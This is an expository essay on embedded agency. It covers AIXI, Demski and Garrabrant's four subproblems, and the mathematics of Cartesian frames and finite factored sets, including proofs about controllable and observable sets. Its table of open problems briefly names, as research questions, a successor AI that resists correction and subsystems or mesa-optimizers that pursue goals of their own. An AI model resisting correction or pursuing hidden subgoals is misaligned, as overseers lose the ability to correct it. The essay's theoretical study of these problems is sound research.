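# Which embedded agency subproblems Cartesian frames and factored sets address

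## What are the problems of embedded agency?

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world and made of the same stuff. People, animals and robots are all embedded agents. The standard mathematical theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that stands outside its world, receives observations from it and sends actions into it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise without that separation and sorts them into four subproblems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Worry about advanced AI is one reason people work on these problems, but Demski and Garrabrant present them as an intellectual puzzle and do not try to tie each one to a particular failure of a future machine.

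### The player outside the game

Demski and Garrabrant explain the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, so even when he is unsure which one it is, he knows what each would do with a given input. Nothing in the game can change how he reasons, so he doesn't need to think about himself and can treat himself as an indivisible atom.

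AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter devised, is Alexei in exact form. At each step *k*, up to a last step *m*, it takes an action *a* and gets back an observation *o* and a reward *r*. Its rule for choosing is:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The program *q* runs on a universal computer *U* and has length ℓ(*q*) in bits. Each program is a candidate world that takes the actions as input and returns a string of observations and rewards. AIXI adds up the weights of all programs that return a particular string. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple worlds count for more. AIXI then multiplies this sum by the reward still to come, adds up the results over everything it might observe, and picks the action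 with the highest total, assuming that it will keep choosing well afterwards. The innermost sum separates the agent from the world, because the actions enter every program from outside and no program has to compute them.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' division of mind from matter, because its policy stays fixed whatever happens in the world. This causes a problem when the world contains a second AIXI. AIXI considers only worlds whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and its own behavior can't be approximated that way, so the true world is outside the class that the first AIXI considers (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025).

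The obvious repair is to use the same rules to explain both the agent's actions and its observations. Wyeth and Hutter analyzed this repair in a very simple world that copies each action back to the agent. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the repaired predictor never becomes fully certain of the copying. But the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and an agent following its own policy might never take them. A rescaled version of the predictor also does learn every deterministic world in the class. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the repair would work in practice. Wyeth and Hutter favor a version that uses reflective oracles, which let such agents reason about one another, though it still assumes unlimited computing power.

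### Emmy inside her world

Alexei plays a video game through a controller, whereas Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which this makes her unlike him: she has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of parts much like those of everything around her.

Without clear inputs and outputs, it is hard to say what choosing an action means. Ordinary optimization needs a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the top score. Alexei's game is such a function. Emmy has only a world that contains her, and which action she takes is a fact about that world. She will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to say that the others would have turned out worse. An agent that can prove things about its own behavior may even end up taking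 five dollars over ten. If another robot runs the same code and has had the same experiences, it is also unclear whether Emmy's decision determines only her own action or the other robot's as well. Demski and Garrabrant group these problems under decision theory.

Embedded world-models are hard because Emmy is smaller than the world she has to model. Textbook Bayesian learning starts with many possible worlds and rules out those that observations contradict. Emmy cannot store even one such world in full detail. The world contains her, so an exact model of it would have to include an exact model of her, as big as she is. She therefore cannot follow the textbook procedure, and its guarantees do not automatically apply to however she does learn.

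Because an embedded agent can improve itself, it also has to worry about what it will become. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to the relation between a principal and the agent who acts on the principal's behalf, except that here the first agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, and the successor is much more intelligent. The first agent has to trust a successor whose reasoning it cannot follow, while the successor has to respect goals that it can see are muddled. This problem is called robust delegation. It includes ordinary learning, since to an embedded agent its own future self is just another part of the world.

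Subsystem alignment is the problem of building an agent from parts that don't work against it or each other. For example, an agent that wants to save the world may create a subsystem to make money, and because that is the subsystem's only goal, it may propose plans that earn a great deal but wreck the world. Such conflicts can arise without anyone intending them, since a search through a rich enough space of solutions can find one that pursues its own goals.

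Demski and Garrabrant deny that these are four separate problems, and the problems do overlap. Emmy can improve herself only because she consists of parts. A world much bigger than she is may hold copies of her, which makes it unclear what her inputs and outputs are. Updateless decision theory tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to, which makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. An agent smaller than its world cannot do that. Progress on one problem may therefore help with others, but a proposed solution to the decision problem may also rely on an unstated assumption that the agent has a world-model no embedded agent could have.

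### The list

Demski and Garrabrant name a few open problems under each heading in their introduction and give longer lists later. The merged lists contain 24 items.

| Subproblem | Item | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Counterfactuals | The agent must judge what would happen if it did, or saw, something else. |
| | Logical counterfactuals | It must do so even for an action that it can prove it will not take. |
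| | Newcomblike reasoning | It must choose well in a world that holds copies or good predictions of it. |
| | Other agents | It must reason about others who are reasoning about it. |
| | Extortion | It needs a policy towards those who threaten harm to get their way. |
| | Coordination | Several agents must find their way to an outcome that suits them all. |
| | Logical updatelessness | It must choose policies as if from an earlier standpoint, without knowing everything that follows from its beliefs. |
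| Embedded world-models | Realizability | The real world is not among the hypotheses that the agent considers. |
| | Logical uncertainty | The agent does not know all the consequences of what it believes. |
| | High-level models | It must think in terms of tables and chairs, not atoms. |
| | Multi-level models | It must move between descriptions of one world at different levels of detail. |
| | Ontological crises | The things it values may have no place in a better model of the world. |
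| | Naturalized induction | It must learn models of the world that include itself. |
| | Anthropic reasoning | It must take account of how many copies of itself exist. |
| Robust delegation | Vingean reflection | The agent must trust a smarter agent whose actions it cannot predict. |
| | Tiling | It must be able to rely on its future selves to go on serving its goals. |
| | Goodhart's law | Hard optimization of a stand-in for a goal tends to pull the two apart. |
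| | Value loading | A successor must learn goals that its maker cannot write down. |
| | Corrigibility | A successor must allow correction although it has an incentive to resist. |
| | Informed oversight | An overseer must understand enough of what a system does to judge it. |
| Subsystem alignment | Benign induction | Learning from evidence must not give rise to hostile optimizers. |
| | Benign optimization | Search in general must not do so either. |
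| | Transparency | The agent's inner workings must be open to inspection. |
| | Mesa-optimizers | A search may find a solution that itself searches, with a different goal. |

Demski and Garrabrant discuss counterfactuals and Goodhart's law at length, but they name extortion, coordination, informed oversight, benign induction, benign optimization and transparency with little or no explanation. Deciding what would count as solving those six therefore takes some interpretation.

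### What a framework can contribute

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) draws on Hutter's agent model, game theory and Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Its framework treats the boundary between agent and environment as one of many ways to divide up the world. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) proposes a second framework, finite factored sets, meant to infer which facts come before which without assuming in advance what variables make up the world.

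A framework of this kind can address an item in the table to very different degrees. It may offer a definition, which makes a notion precise, or a result, which is a proven statement about that notion. It may also come with a suggestion, which is a use that its author proposes but does not work out. An item is untouched if the framework has no object that could represent the thing in question.

An exact definition may not solve a problem by itself. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* calls a set of worlds "ensurable" if some choice by the agent guarantees that the actual world is in the set. This doesn't determine whether an agent that can ensure it stays dry should carry an umbrella. Garrabrant explicitly limits the theory to what an agent could do, leaving out what it does or should do. Wyeth and Hutter have a related complaint about an older proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. In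 its most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. Wyeth and Hutter write that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but assumes so little that they doubt its use as a theory of intelligence.

Still, definitions matter more here than they would in engineering. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that people now think about agency using the wrong basic concepts. They say that the answers to their puzzles need not run on any computer, and that they want to understand Emmy in the way AIXI lets us understand Alexei. Nobody can run AIXI either, so it would be unfair to fault a new framework merely for being impractical.

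The suggestions about embedded agency in the paper on factored sets deserve more suspicion. They appear in its last part, which Garrabrant warns is "much more speculative than the rest of the paper", and he adds that some of the avenues in it will very likely turn out to be dead ends.

### Worlds and the questions one can ask about them

Both frameworks start from a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things could go at some chosen level of detail. The theorist writes down this set from outside, which Alexei could do but Emmy could not, and adds the agent's point of view afterwards. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives an example with four worlds, in which the agent either takes an umbrella or leaves it, and there is either rain or sun. We can label the worlds UR, US, NR and NS, with U for umbrella and N for none.

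A partition divides such a set into non-empty parts so that every world lies in exactly one part. In the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant suggests reading a partition as a question about a hidden world, with one part for each possible answer. "Is it raining?" is the partition {UR, NR}, {US, NS}, and "Is there an umbrella?" is {UR, US}, {NR, NS}. The parts can differ in size, as in "Does the agent get wet?", which is {NR}, {UR, US, NS}. A set of four worlds has fifteen partitions, ranging from the empty question, which has only one answer, to the question with a different answer for each world.

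One partition is finer than another if it makes all the distinctions the other makes, and perhaps more. Formally, X is finer than Y, and Y is coarser than X, if any two worlds that share a part in X also share a part in Y. In many pairs, neither partition is finer than the other. For example, the rain question separates UR from US but not from NR, while the wetness question does the reverse.

Any two partitions have a common refinement, the coarsest partition that is finer than both, which corresponds to hearing the answers to both questions. The answers about rain and the umbrella together identify a single world. The common refinement of rain and wetness is {NR}, {UR}, {US, NS}, so someone who hears both of those answers still cannot tell whether the agent carried an umbrella on a sunny day.

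Refinement also applies to whole sets of worlds. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper for philosophers, gives the example of a set of worlds that records whether Amy has a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch, but not what socks she wears. A more detailed set also records whether her socks are red or yellow. A function maps the detailed worlds to the coarse ones by dropping the socks, which sorts the detailed worlds into parts, one for each lunch. Garrabrant explained to Filan (2021), in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, that a partition is the information that remains of a function when one ignores its target and looks only at its source. A coarser description of the world is therefore equivalent to a partition of the detailed worlds.

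## What is a Cartesian frame, and what has been proved about it?

The four worlds of the umbrella example do not specify an agent, so they leave open who decides about the umbrella and who finds out about the rain. A Cartesian frame adds this information. Garrabrant and colleagues describe frames as a way to add a first-person perspective, with its choices and uncertainty, to a set of possible worlds. The same set can have many different frames.

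### Rows, columns and worlds

Let *W* be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over *W* is a triple *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·). Here *A* is the set of ways the agent can be, *E* is the set of ways the environment can be, and the dot is a function that takes each pair (*a*, *e*) to a world *a* · *e* in *W*. If both sets are small, we can draw the frame as a matrix, with a row for each member of *A* and a column for each member of *E*:

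$$C=\begin{array}{c|cc} & e_1 & e_2\\ \hline a_1 & a_1\cdot e_1 & a_1\cdot e_2\\ a_2 & a_2\cdot e_1 & a_2\cdot e_2\end{array}$$

A Cartesian frame can be drawn as a matrix in which the agent picks the row, the state of the environment fixes the column, and the cell where they cross holds the resulting world. Decision theorists already draw matrices like this. Garrabrant and colleagues mention Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put money in an opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The rows are "take one box" and "take both", and the columns are "money in the box" and "no money". Cartesian frames add the ability to draw many matrices over the same worlds and calculate how they are related.

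Either set may be infinite. A world in *W* may appear in several cells, or in none. The worlds that appear in the matrix form the frame's image.

The environment is everything outside the agent, so it can include other agents. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, gives the example of a sports team in the *Alignment Newsletter*. If the whole team is the agent, the environment includes the other team and the playing field. If a single player is the agent, the environment also includes that player's teammates. Both frames describe the same match, and neither is the correct one. In AIXI, by contrast, Hutter's formula fixes a single boundary between agent and environment.

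The rows can belong to something that doesn't act. In another of Shah's examples, the "agent" is the atmosphere, which either traps sunlight or does not, and in its environment the ice sheets either melt or do not. The world is Hot if both happen, Cool if neither does, and Neutral otherwise. Shah picked this example because it is so unnatural, but it meets the definition, so we cannot use the definition to determine which things in the world are agents.

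### Comparing frames

Mathematicians had studied such matrices before, under the name of Chu spaces. Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, so they come with a ready-made notion of a map from one frame to another, called a morphism. A morphism from *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) to *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆) is a pair of functions, *g* from *A* to *B* and *h* from *F* to *E*, such that

$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f\quad\text{for all } a\in A,\ f\in F.$$

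The function *g* translates each option in *C* into an option in *D*, and *h* translates each environment of *D* into an environment of *C*. The equation requires that an option in *C*, paired with the translated environment, produce the same world as the translated option paired with the original environment. Garrabrant (2020) proves in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that *D*'s agent can therefore guarantee everything that *C*'s agent can, so it is at least as strong.

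Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. Each cell here holds a number for how much she likes that outcome. The seaside road gives 1 in rain, 5 in cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway always gives 5. If she discovers a country road that always gives 6, her new frame has a third row. There is a morphism from the old frame to the new one that sends each road and each kind of weather to itself. There is none in the other direction, because no cell of the old frame contains a 6.

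Swapping the agent and the environment produces another frame, called the dual and written *C*\*. This turns the matrix's rows into columns, and doing it twice brings back the original. It also reverses every morphism, so each theorem about agents has a corresponding theorem about environments. One consequence Garrabrant notes is that if the agent can guarantee that the actual world is in a set *S*, the environment has no state that rules *S* out. Otherwise a row entirely inside *S* would cross a column entirely outside it, and the world in that cell would be both in *S* and not in *S*.

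Other models of agents have a similar symmetry. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), an agent is a rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is a rule that does the same for the next observation. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Such models are symmetric because they require very little of an agent, which needs neither goals nor knowledge.

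Two frames can look different even though the agent's situation is the same in both. Suppose the agent can carry the umbrella in its left or its right hand, but the worlds in *W* record only whether there is an umbrella. The rows for the two hands then have the same world in every column. Merging all duplicate rows and columns gives the frame's biextensional collapse. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are the same except for the names of the rows and columns. The theory treats equivalent frames as the same frame. Which rows are duplicates depends on *W*, since more detailed worlds could also record the hand.

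### The umbrella example

Suppose first that the agent has to decide about the umbrella without knowing the weather. It has two options:

$$C_1=\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{rain} & \text{sun}\\ \hline \text{umbrella} & UR & US\\ \text{none} & NR & NS\end{array}$$

If the agent knows the weather, it can also let its choice depend on it, which adds two rows:

$$C_2=\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{rain} & \text{sun}\\ \hline \text{umbrella} & UR & US\\ \text{none} & NR & NS\\ \text{umbrella only if rain} & UR & NS\\ \text{umbrella only if sun} & NR & US\end{array}$$

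Three definitions describe what the agent can do and see in each frame. A set *S* is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside *S*:

$$\mathrm{Ensure}(C)=\{S\subseteq W : \exists a\in A\ \forall e\in E,\ a\cdot e\in S\}$$

It is controllable if both *S* and its complement are ensurable, so that the agent can settle the matter either way.

*S* is observable if, for any two options *a*₀ and *a*₁, the agent also has the option "*a*₀ if *S* holds, *a*₁ if not". This option is a single row *a* that agrees with *a*₀ in every column where *a* leads into *S*, and with *a*₁ in every other column. Garrabrant's slides list the following sets for the two frames under these definitions.

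| | Two-row frame | Four-row frame |
|---|---|---|
| Ensurable | {UR, US}, {NR, NS}, all four sets of three worlds, and *W* | The same, plus {UR, NS} and {NR, US} |
| Controllable | {UR, US}, {NR, NS} | The same, plus {UR, NS} and {NR, US} |
| Observable | The empty set and *W* | The same, plus {UR, NR} and {US, NS} |

In both frames the agent can ensure that it stays dry ({UR, US, NS}) by taking the umbrella. It cannot control whether it gets wet, because no row guarantees NR. In the two-row frame it controls only whether there is an umbrella. In the four-row frame it also controls whether the umbrella matches the weather ({UR, NS}) or not ({NR, US}).

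Rain is the set {UR, NR}. To observe it in the two-row frame, the agent would need a row with UR under rain and NS under sun, which that frame lacks. The four-row frame has that row and every other combination, so rain is observable there. The empty set and *W* are always trivially observable, because choosing between two options based on a condition that never holds, or always holds, just gives the agent one of those options.

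The agent in the four-row frame observes the rain only in the sense that its options include every policy that depends on rain. The frame does not represent a sensor or a moment of looking. If even one of these policies is missing, the agent does not observe rain at all.

Garrabrant's slides add a third column to the example, in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born. Every row in that column leads to the same world M. Any set the agent can ensure must contain M, so the set's complement can't be ensurable. The agent therefore controls nothing, even though it still decides about the umbrella whenever it exists. The number of observable sets rises from four to eight, because the agent can let its choice depend on any combination of rain, sun and meteor.

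Deleting the meteor column restores the four-row frame and the agent's control. But the definitions treat every column equally and frames have no probabilities, so the theory gives no reason to delete a column just because it is unlikely. The definition is too fragile to describe what real agents control unless we first choose which environments to include.

### Why no fact is both observable and controllable

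In the umbrella frames, no set appears in both the controllable and the observable row of the table. This holds generally.

**Theorem.** If a frame has at least one column, no set of worlds is both controllable and observable in it.

The proof uses the lemma that if *S* is observable, every column lies entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it. Suppose some column *e* is mixed, so that in *e* some option *a*₀ leads into *S* and another option *a*₁ leads outside it. Because *S* is observable, the agent also has an option *a* that amounts to "*a*₁ if *S* holds, *a*₀ if not". If *a* leads into *S* in column *e*, it must lead to the same world as *a*₁, which is outside *S*. If *a* leads outside *S*, it must lead to the same world as *a*₀, which is inside *S*. Both cases are contradictory, so no column is mixed.

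Suppose *S* is controllable. Then one row lies entirely inside *S* and another lies entirely outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so every column is mixed. If there is at least one column, the lemma implies that *S* is not observable, which proves the theorem.

The condition about columns is necessary. In a frame with rows but no columns, every set is both controllable and observable, because the definitions only place requirements on columns. Garrabrant shows that such frames are the only exceptions. Relatedly, any set that is both ensurable and observable contains the frame's whole image, so the agent can both guarantee and observe only what would have been true anyway.

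The theorem means that an agent cannot make its choice depend on what that same choice will be. To observe whether it takes the umbrella, the agent in the example would need the policy "leave the umbrella if I take it, and take it if I leave it". Shah compares this to the sentence "this sentence is false". An agent can look back on an earlier decision, but representing this requires a new frame for the later decisions, in which the earlier one is part of the environment.

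An agent can therefore lose some of its observations when it gains power. Suppose the agent in the four-row frame gets a machine that seeds clouds. This adds a fifth row, "take the umbrella and make it rain", which leads to UR in both columns. There is a morphism from the old frame to the new one, so the agent is at least as strong as before. But the sun column now contains both sunny and rainy worlds, so rain is no longer observable. The agent may still know what the weather would have been without the machine, but the four possible worlds don't include that information.

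The lemma's condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the two-row frame, each column is entirely rainy or entirely sunny, but the agent still cannot observe rain because it lacks the mixed policies. For a fact to be observable, the environment alone must determine it, and the agent must have the options to respond to it.

The theorem also applies only within a single frame. Transposing the four-row frame gives its dual, which swaps the agent and the environment. The dual has one row of rainy worlds and one row of sunny worlds, so rain is controllable there. In general, any fact that is observable in a frame and could turn out either way is controllable in the frame's dual.

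### Combining frames, and an error in the theory

Garrabrant gives a second proof of the theorem by splitting the agent in two. The product of two frames, written *C* & *D*, describes an agent that prepares an option for each of two situations, while the environment determines which situation arises. The four-row umbrella frame is the product of a frame with only the rain column and a frame with only the sun column. The agent has two options in each frame, so it has four in the product.

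A set is ensurable in a product of two frames exactly when it is ensurable in both. In the rain frame the agent can ensure any set with at least one rainy world, and in the sun frame any set with at least one sunny world. Nine sets contain at least one of each, which matches the nine ensurable sets in the table.

In general, *S* is observable if and only if the frame is equivalent to a product of two parts, one with only worlds inside *S* and the other with only worlds outside it. If the agent can also ensure *S* in the whole frame, it must be able to ensure *S* in the part where *S* is always false, which is possible only if that part has no columns. If the agent can also ensure the complement of *S*, the other part has no columns either. So a set can be both observable and controllable only in a frame with no possible environments.

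There is also a sum of two frames, *C* ⊕ *D*, in which the agent decides which of two games to play. Setting aside the frame with neither rows nor columns, the agent can ensure something in the sum exactly if it can ensure it in at least one of the games. Garrabrant at first asserted that the same was true of what the agent can control. Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample in the comments on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, with two frames over the worlds *x* and *y*:

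$$C=\begin{pmatrix} y & x\\ x & x\end{pmatrix}\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix} x & y\\ y & y\end{pmatrix}$$

In *C* the agent can guarantee *x* by choosing the bottom row, but no row guarantees *y*. In *D* it can guarantee *y* but not *x*. It controls nothing in either game. But an agent that can choose between the games can play *C* to get *x* or *D* to get *y*, so it controls which world results. Garrabrant agreed and deleted the claim, saying this was the danger of proofs marked "trivial". Early versions of the theory dealt only with ensurable sets, and controllable sets were added much later. Nothing else seemed to depend on the false claim.

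Kumar also translated the theory into higher-order logic, a formal language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, announced in its *June 2021 Newsletter* (2021) that this work included machine-verified proofs of all the theorems. Such proofs show that the theorems follow from the definitions, but they can't show whether the formal notion of an observable set is a good account of observing.

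### What a frame takes for granted

The agent outside its world has what Demski and Garrabrant call a "known functional relationship" with its environment, with inputs and outputs that the theorist specifies in advance. In a frame, the inputs and outputs follow from the matrix. Garrabrant's slides compare controllable sets to outputs and observable sets to inputs. It is a theorem about frames that inputs and outputs never overlap, which the older picture has to assume. This helps with an agent like Emmy, whose first problem is that she has no clearly defined inputs and outputs.

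Each column of a frame is still a function from the agent's options to worlds, much like Alexei's video game. The framework lets us represent that function in many ways and compare the results, but it does not explain how Emmy could get such a function.

A Cartesian frame also assumes that the agent can choose freely among the rows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this their most fundamental building block, and cite the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who defined an act as a proposition that an agent can make true if he pleases. Shah points out that a theory starting from choice cannot be applied directly to deterministic physical laws. He takes the theory to describe how agency looks from the inside, to someone who already treats part of the world as able to choose.

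Frames also contain no beliefs, no preferences and no rule for choosing. The driver's matrix includes numbers for how much she likes each outcome, but not the probability of each kind of weather. The seaside road beats the highway on average only if sun is more than twice as likely as rain, which the frame doesn't specify. The country road is better than the highway in any weather, but this doesn't imply that she will avoid the highway, because the frame doesn't include a rule that she picks what she likes. Similarly, the matrix for Newcomb's problem omits the predictor's accuracy, which most of the argument about that problem depends on. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities over environments to future work and expect preferences to be easier to add.

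Shah likes the framework. He writes that people in AI safety had talked for years about where to draw the line around an agent without a good formal account of it, and that frames let them compare different lines. The idea that an observable fact must be wholly under the environment's control was new to him. He could also reconstruct many of the theorems in plain words, mostly without reading the proofs, which is one of his tests for whether a theory is useful. The general definition of a subagent failed that test, and he left it out of his summary.

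Abel and colleagues (2025) have since come to a similar view of the boundary from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. Their paper, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, concludes that any basic science of agency has to be relative to a frame.

But Shah also warns readers not to expect a result that would let them look at a neural network and find agents inside it. A frame can't do this by itself, because a complete record of what a system and its surroundings did describes only one world, which fills one cell of the frame's matrix. To fill in the other cells, whoever draws the frame must already know what would have happened if the system had acted differently or its surroundings had been different.

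## What is a finite factored set, and what has been proved about it?

A Cartesian frame divides the world into an agent and its environment, while a finite factored set divides it into any finite number of independent pieces, none of which has to be an agent. Garrabrant devised finite factored sets as an alternative to Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To draw such a graph, one must first choose the variables. Garrabrant instead starts from a bare set and treats every partition of it, and so every question about its elements, as a variable.

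### Writing a set as a product

A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization of it. A factorization of a set *S* is a collection *B* of partitions of *S*, called factors. Each factor must have at least two parts, and if we pick one part from each factor, exactly one element of *S* must lie in all the parts we picked. If we think of each factor as a question and its parts as the possible answers, every combination of answers identifies exactly one element.

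Take the four strings of two bits and three questions about them: "What is the first bit?" (*B*₁), "What is the second bit?" (*B*₂) and "Do the bits differ?" (*D*). As partitions, they are:

$$B_1=\{\{00,01\},\{10,11\}\}\qquad B_2=\{\{00,10\},\{01,11\}\}\qquad D=\{\{00,11\},\{01,10\}\}$$

*B*₁ and *B*₂ form a factorization because any first bit can go with any second bit. *B*₁ and *D* form another, since the first bit and whether the bits differ also identify the string. So do *B*₂ and *D*. The only other factorization has a single factor that separates all four strings. "Are both bits 1?" cannot be a factor because the answer is yes for one string and no for three, whereas in a product each answer to a factor holds for the same number of elements.

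The size of *S* is the product of the number of answers to each factor. A set with a prime number of elements therefore has only the trivial factorization, with one factor. Other sets can have many more. A set with six elements has 61 factorizations, and a set with twelve has 13,638,241. Garrabrant was surprised to find the sequence of these counts missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and added it in April 2021.

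Garrabrant also allows a model, which is a factored set *S* with a function from *S* to the set of possible worlds. Several elements of *S* may map to the same world, so *S* can contain distinctions that the worlds leave out. This helps when the number of worlds is prime, because the set of worlds itself then has no useful factorization. The umbrella example with the meteor has five worlds, but the agent's four policies and the environment's three states make twelve pairs, which map to those five worlds.

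### History, orthogonality and time

The history of a question *X*, written *h*(*X*), is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer. There is always a smallest one because, if two different sets each determine the answer, the factors they share also determine it.

To see why, suppose the factors in *C* settle *X* and so do the factors in *C*′. Let *s* and *t* be any two elements that agree on all the shared factors. Every combination of answers is possible, so *S* also contains an element *u* that matches *s* on *C* and *t* on every other factor. Because *u* and *s* agree on *C*, they have the same answer to *X*. Because *s* and *t* agree on the shared factors, *u* also agrees with *t* on all of *C*′, so *u* and *t* have the same answer to *X*. Therefore *s* and *t* have the same answer, which means the shared factors settle *X*. Garrabrant calls the function that builds mixtures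 like *u* the chimera function.

Two definitions rest on histories. *X* and *Y* are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and *X* is before *Y* if the history of *Y* includes the whole history of *X*:

$$X\perp Y\iff h(X)\cap h(Y)=\varnothing\qquad\qquad X\le Y\iff h(X)\subseteq h(Y)$$

If the history of *Y* also includes further factors, *X* is strictly before *Y*.

Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the factors of the two-bit set. The history of the first bit is {*B*₁} and the history of the second is {*B*₂}, so the two bits are orthogonal and neither is before the other. Determining whether the bits differ requires both of them, so *h*(*D*) = {*B*₁, *B*₂}. The first bit is therefore strictly before *D* and not orthogonal to it. Twelve of the fifteen partitions have both factors in their history, so each of the twelve is before the other eleven, and they count as simultaneous.

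This order depends on the factorization. If *B*₁ and *D* are the factors, the first bit is orthogonal to *D*, and both are strictly before the second bit. That would suit a process in which someone writes down a bit, decides independently whether to flip it, and writes the result next to it. The same four strings fit either story, and Garrabrant is mainly interested in inferring the right one from data.

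"Before" describes what an answer can depend on across all the possibilities, not when someone could know it in a particular case. In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) explain "before" by imagining that the factors become known one at a time. They write that if *X* is before *Y*, the value of *X* is always settled no later than that of *Y*. This is true when *Y* is *D*, which stays open until both bits are known, but not when *Y* is "Are both bits 1?" The second bit is before that question too, but if the first bit turns out to be 0, the answer is already no while the second bit is still unknown.

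Garrabrant also shows that orthogonality alone determines the order, because *X* is before *Y* exactly when everything orthogonal to *Y* is orthogonal to *X*. If the history of *X* contained a factor missing from the history of *Y*, that factor would be orthogonal to *Y* but not to *X*. He considers this a natural account of time that holds beyond factored sets.

### What happens when one learns something

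Learning a fact can make independent factors dependent. Suppose we learn that the two bits are equal, so the string is in *E* = {00, 11}. Then either *B*₁ or *B*₂ alone determines the first bit. The sets {*B*₁} and {*B*₂} have no factor in common, so the argument for a smallest set fails. It fails because mixing 00 and 11 gives 01 or 10, which are outside *E*.

Garrabrant fixes this by adding a second condition. A set *C* of factors must settle *X* within *E*, and whenever we combine the values of *C* from one element of *E* with the values of the other factors from another, the result must also be in *E*. The history of *X* given *E* is the smallest set of factors that meets both conditions. In the example, only the empty set and {*B*₁, *B*₂} meet the second condition, and the empty set doesn't settle either bit. So given that the bits are equal, the history of each bit contains both factors.

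*X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z*, written *X* ⊥ *Y* | *Z*, if for every answer to *Z* their histories given that answer have no factor in common. The two bits are orthogonal, but not orthogonal given *D*. Conditioning can also create orthogonality. With three bits, the pair made of the first and second and the pair made of the second and third are not orthogonal, because they share the second bit as a factor. Given the second bit, one pair depends only on the first bit and the other only on the third, so the pairs become orthogonal.

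A variable is orthogonal to itself given *Z* exactly when *Z* determines its value, because its history given *Z* is empty only in that case. Conditional orthogonality can therefore also express that one variable is a function of another.

### The fundamental theorem

None of this has involved probabilities. A probability distribution *P* factorizes over a factored set if the factors are independent under *P*, so that the probability of each element is the product of the probabilities of its answers to the factors. Every way of tossing two separate coins gives such a distribution over the two-bit strings. Let *p* be the probability that the first coin shows 1, and *q* the probability that the second does. If the first bit were independent of whether the bits differ, the following difference would be zero:

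$$P(\text{first bit is 1, bits differ})-P(\text{first bit is 1})\,P(\text{bits differ})=p(1-p)(1-2q)$$

With fair coins, *q* is one half and the difference is zero, so the two facts are statistically independent although they are not orthogonal. But this relies on the second coin being exactly fair. If it shows 1 with probability 0.51, the bits differ 51% of the time when the first bit is 0 and 49% of the time when it is 1.

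Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point with a 51% coin, but they bias the first coin, which changes nothing by itself. As long as the second coin is fair, the bits differ half the time whatever the first coin shows. Their conclusion is correct if the second coin is biased instead. But the two bits are independent of each other no matter how biased the coins are.

The fundamental theorem turns this contrast into a general fact.

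**Theorem.** Let *X*, *Y* and *Z* be partitions of a finite factored set. Then *X* ⊥ *Y* | *Z* if and only if, for every distribution *P* that factorizes over the set and all answers *x*, *y* and *z*,

$$P(x\cap z)\,P(y\cap z)=P(x\cap y\cap z)\,P(z)$$

The equation expresses the independence of *X* and *Y* given *Z* without dividing by zero. The theorem would be false without the word "every", as the fair coins show, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the equation holds for all factorizing distributions if it holds for all those in some small region. The possible pairs of coins form a square with coordinates *p* and *q*. The first bit is independent of *D* only on the line where *q* is one half and on the two edges where the first coin always lands the same way, and these lines contain no region of the square, however small.

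### How the proof works

Garrabrant proves the theorem with polynomials. Give each answer to each factor a positive weight, say *a*₀ and *a*₁ for the first bit and *b*₀ and *b*₁ for the second. The polynomial of a set is the sum, over its elements, of the products of their weights:

$$Q_{\text{all}}=(a_0+a_1)(b_0+b_1)\qquad Q_{\text{first is 1}}=a_1(b_0+b_1)\qquad Q_{\text{differ}}=a_0b_1+a_1b_0$$

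A set's probability is its polynomial divided by the polynomial of the whole set, so independence is an equation between products of polynomials. If *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z*, the polynomials split into one piece for the history of *X* and another for the remaining factors, and the equation holds for any weights. This proves the easy direction, that orthogonality implies independence.

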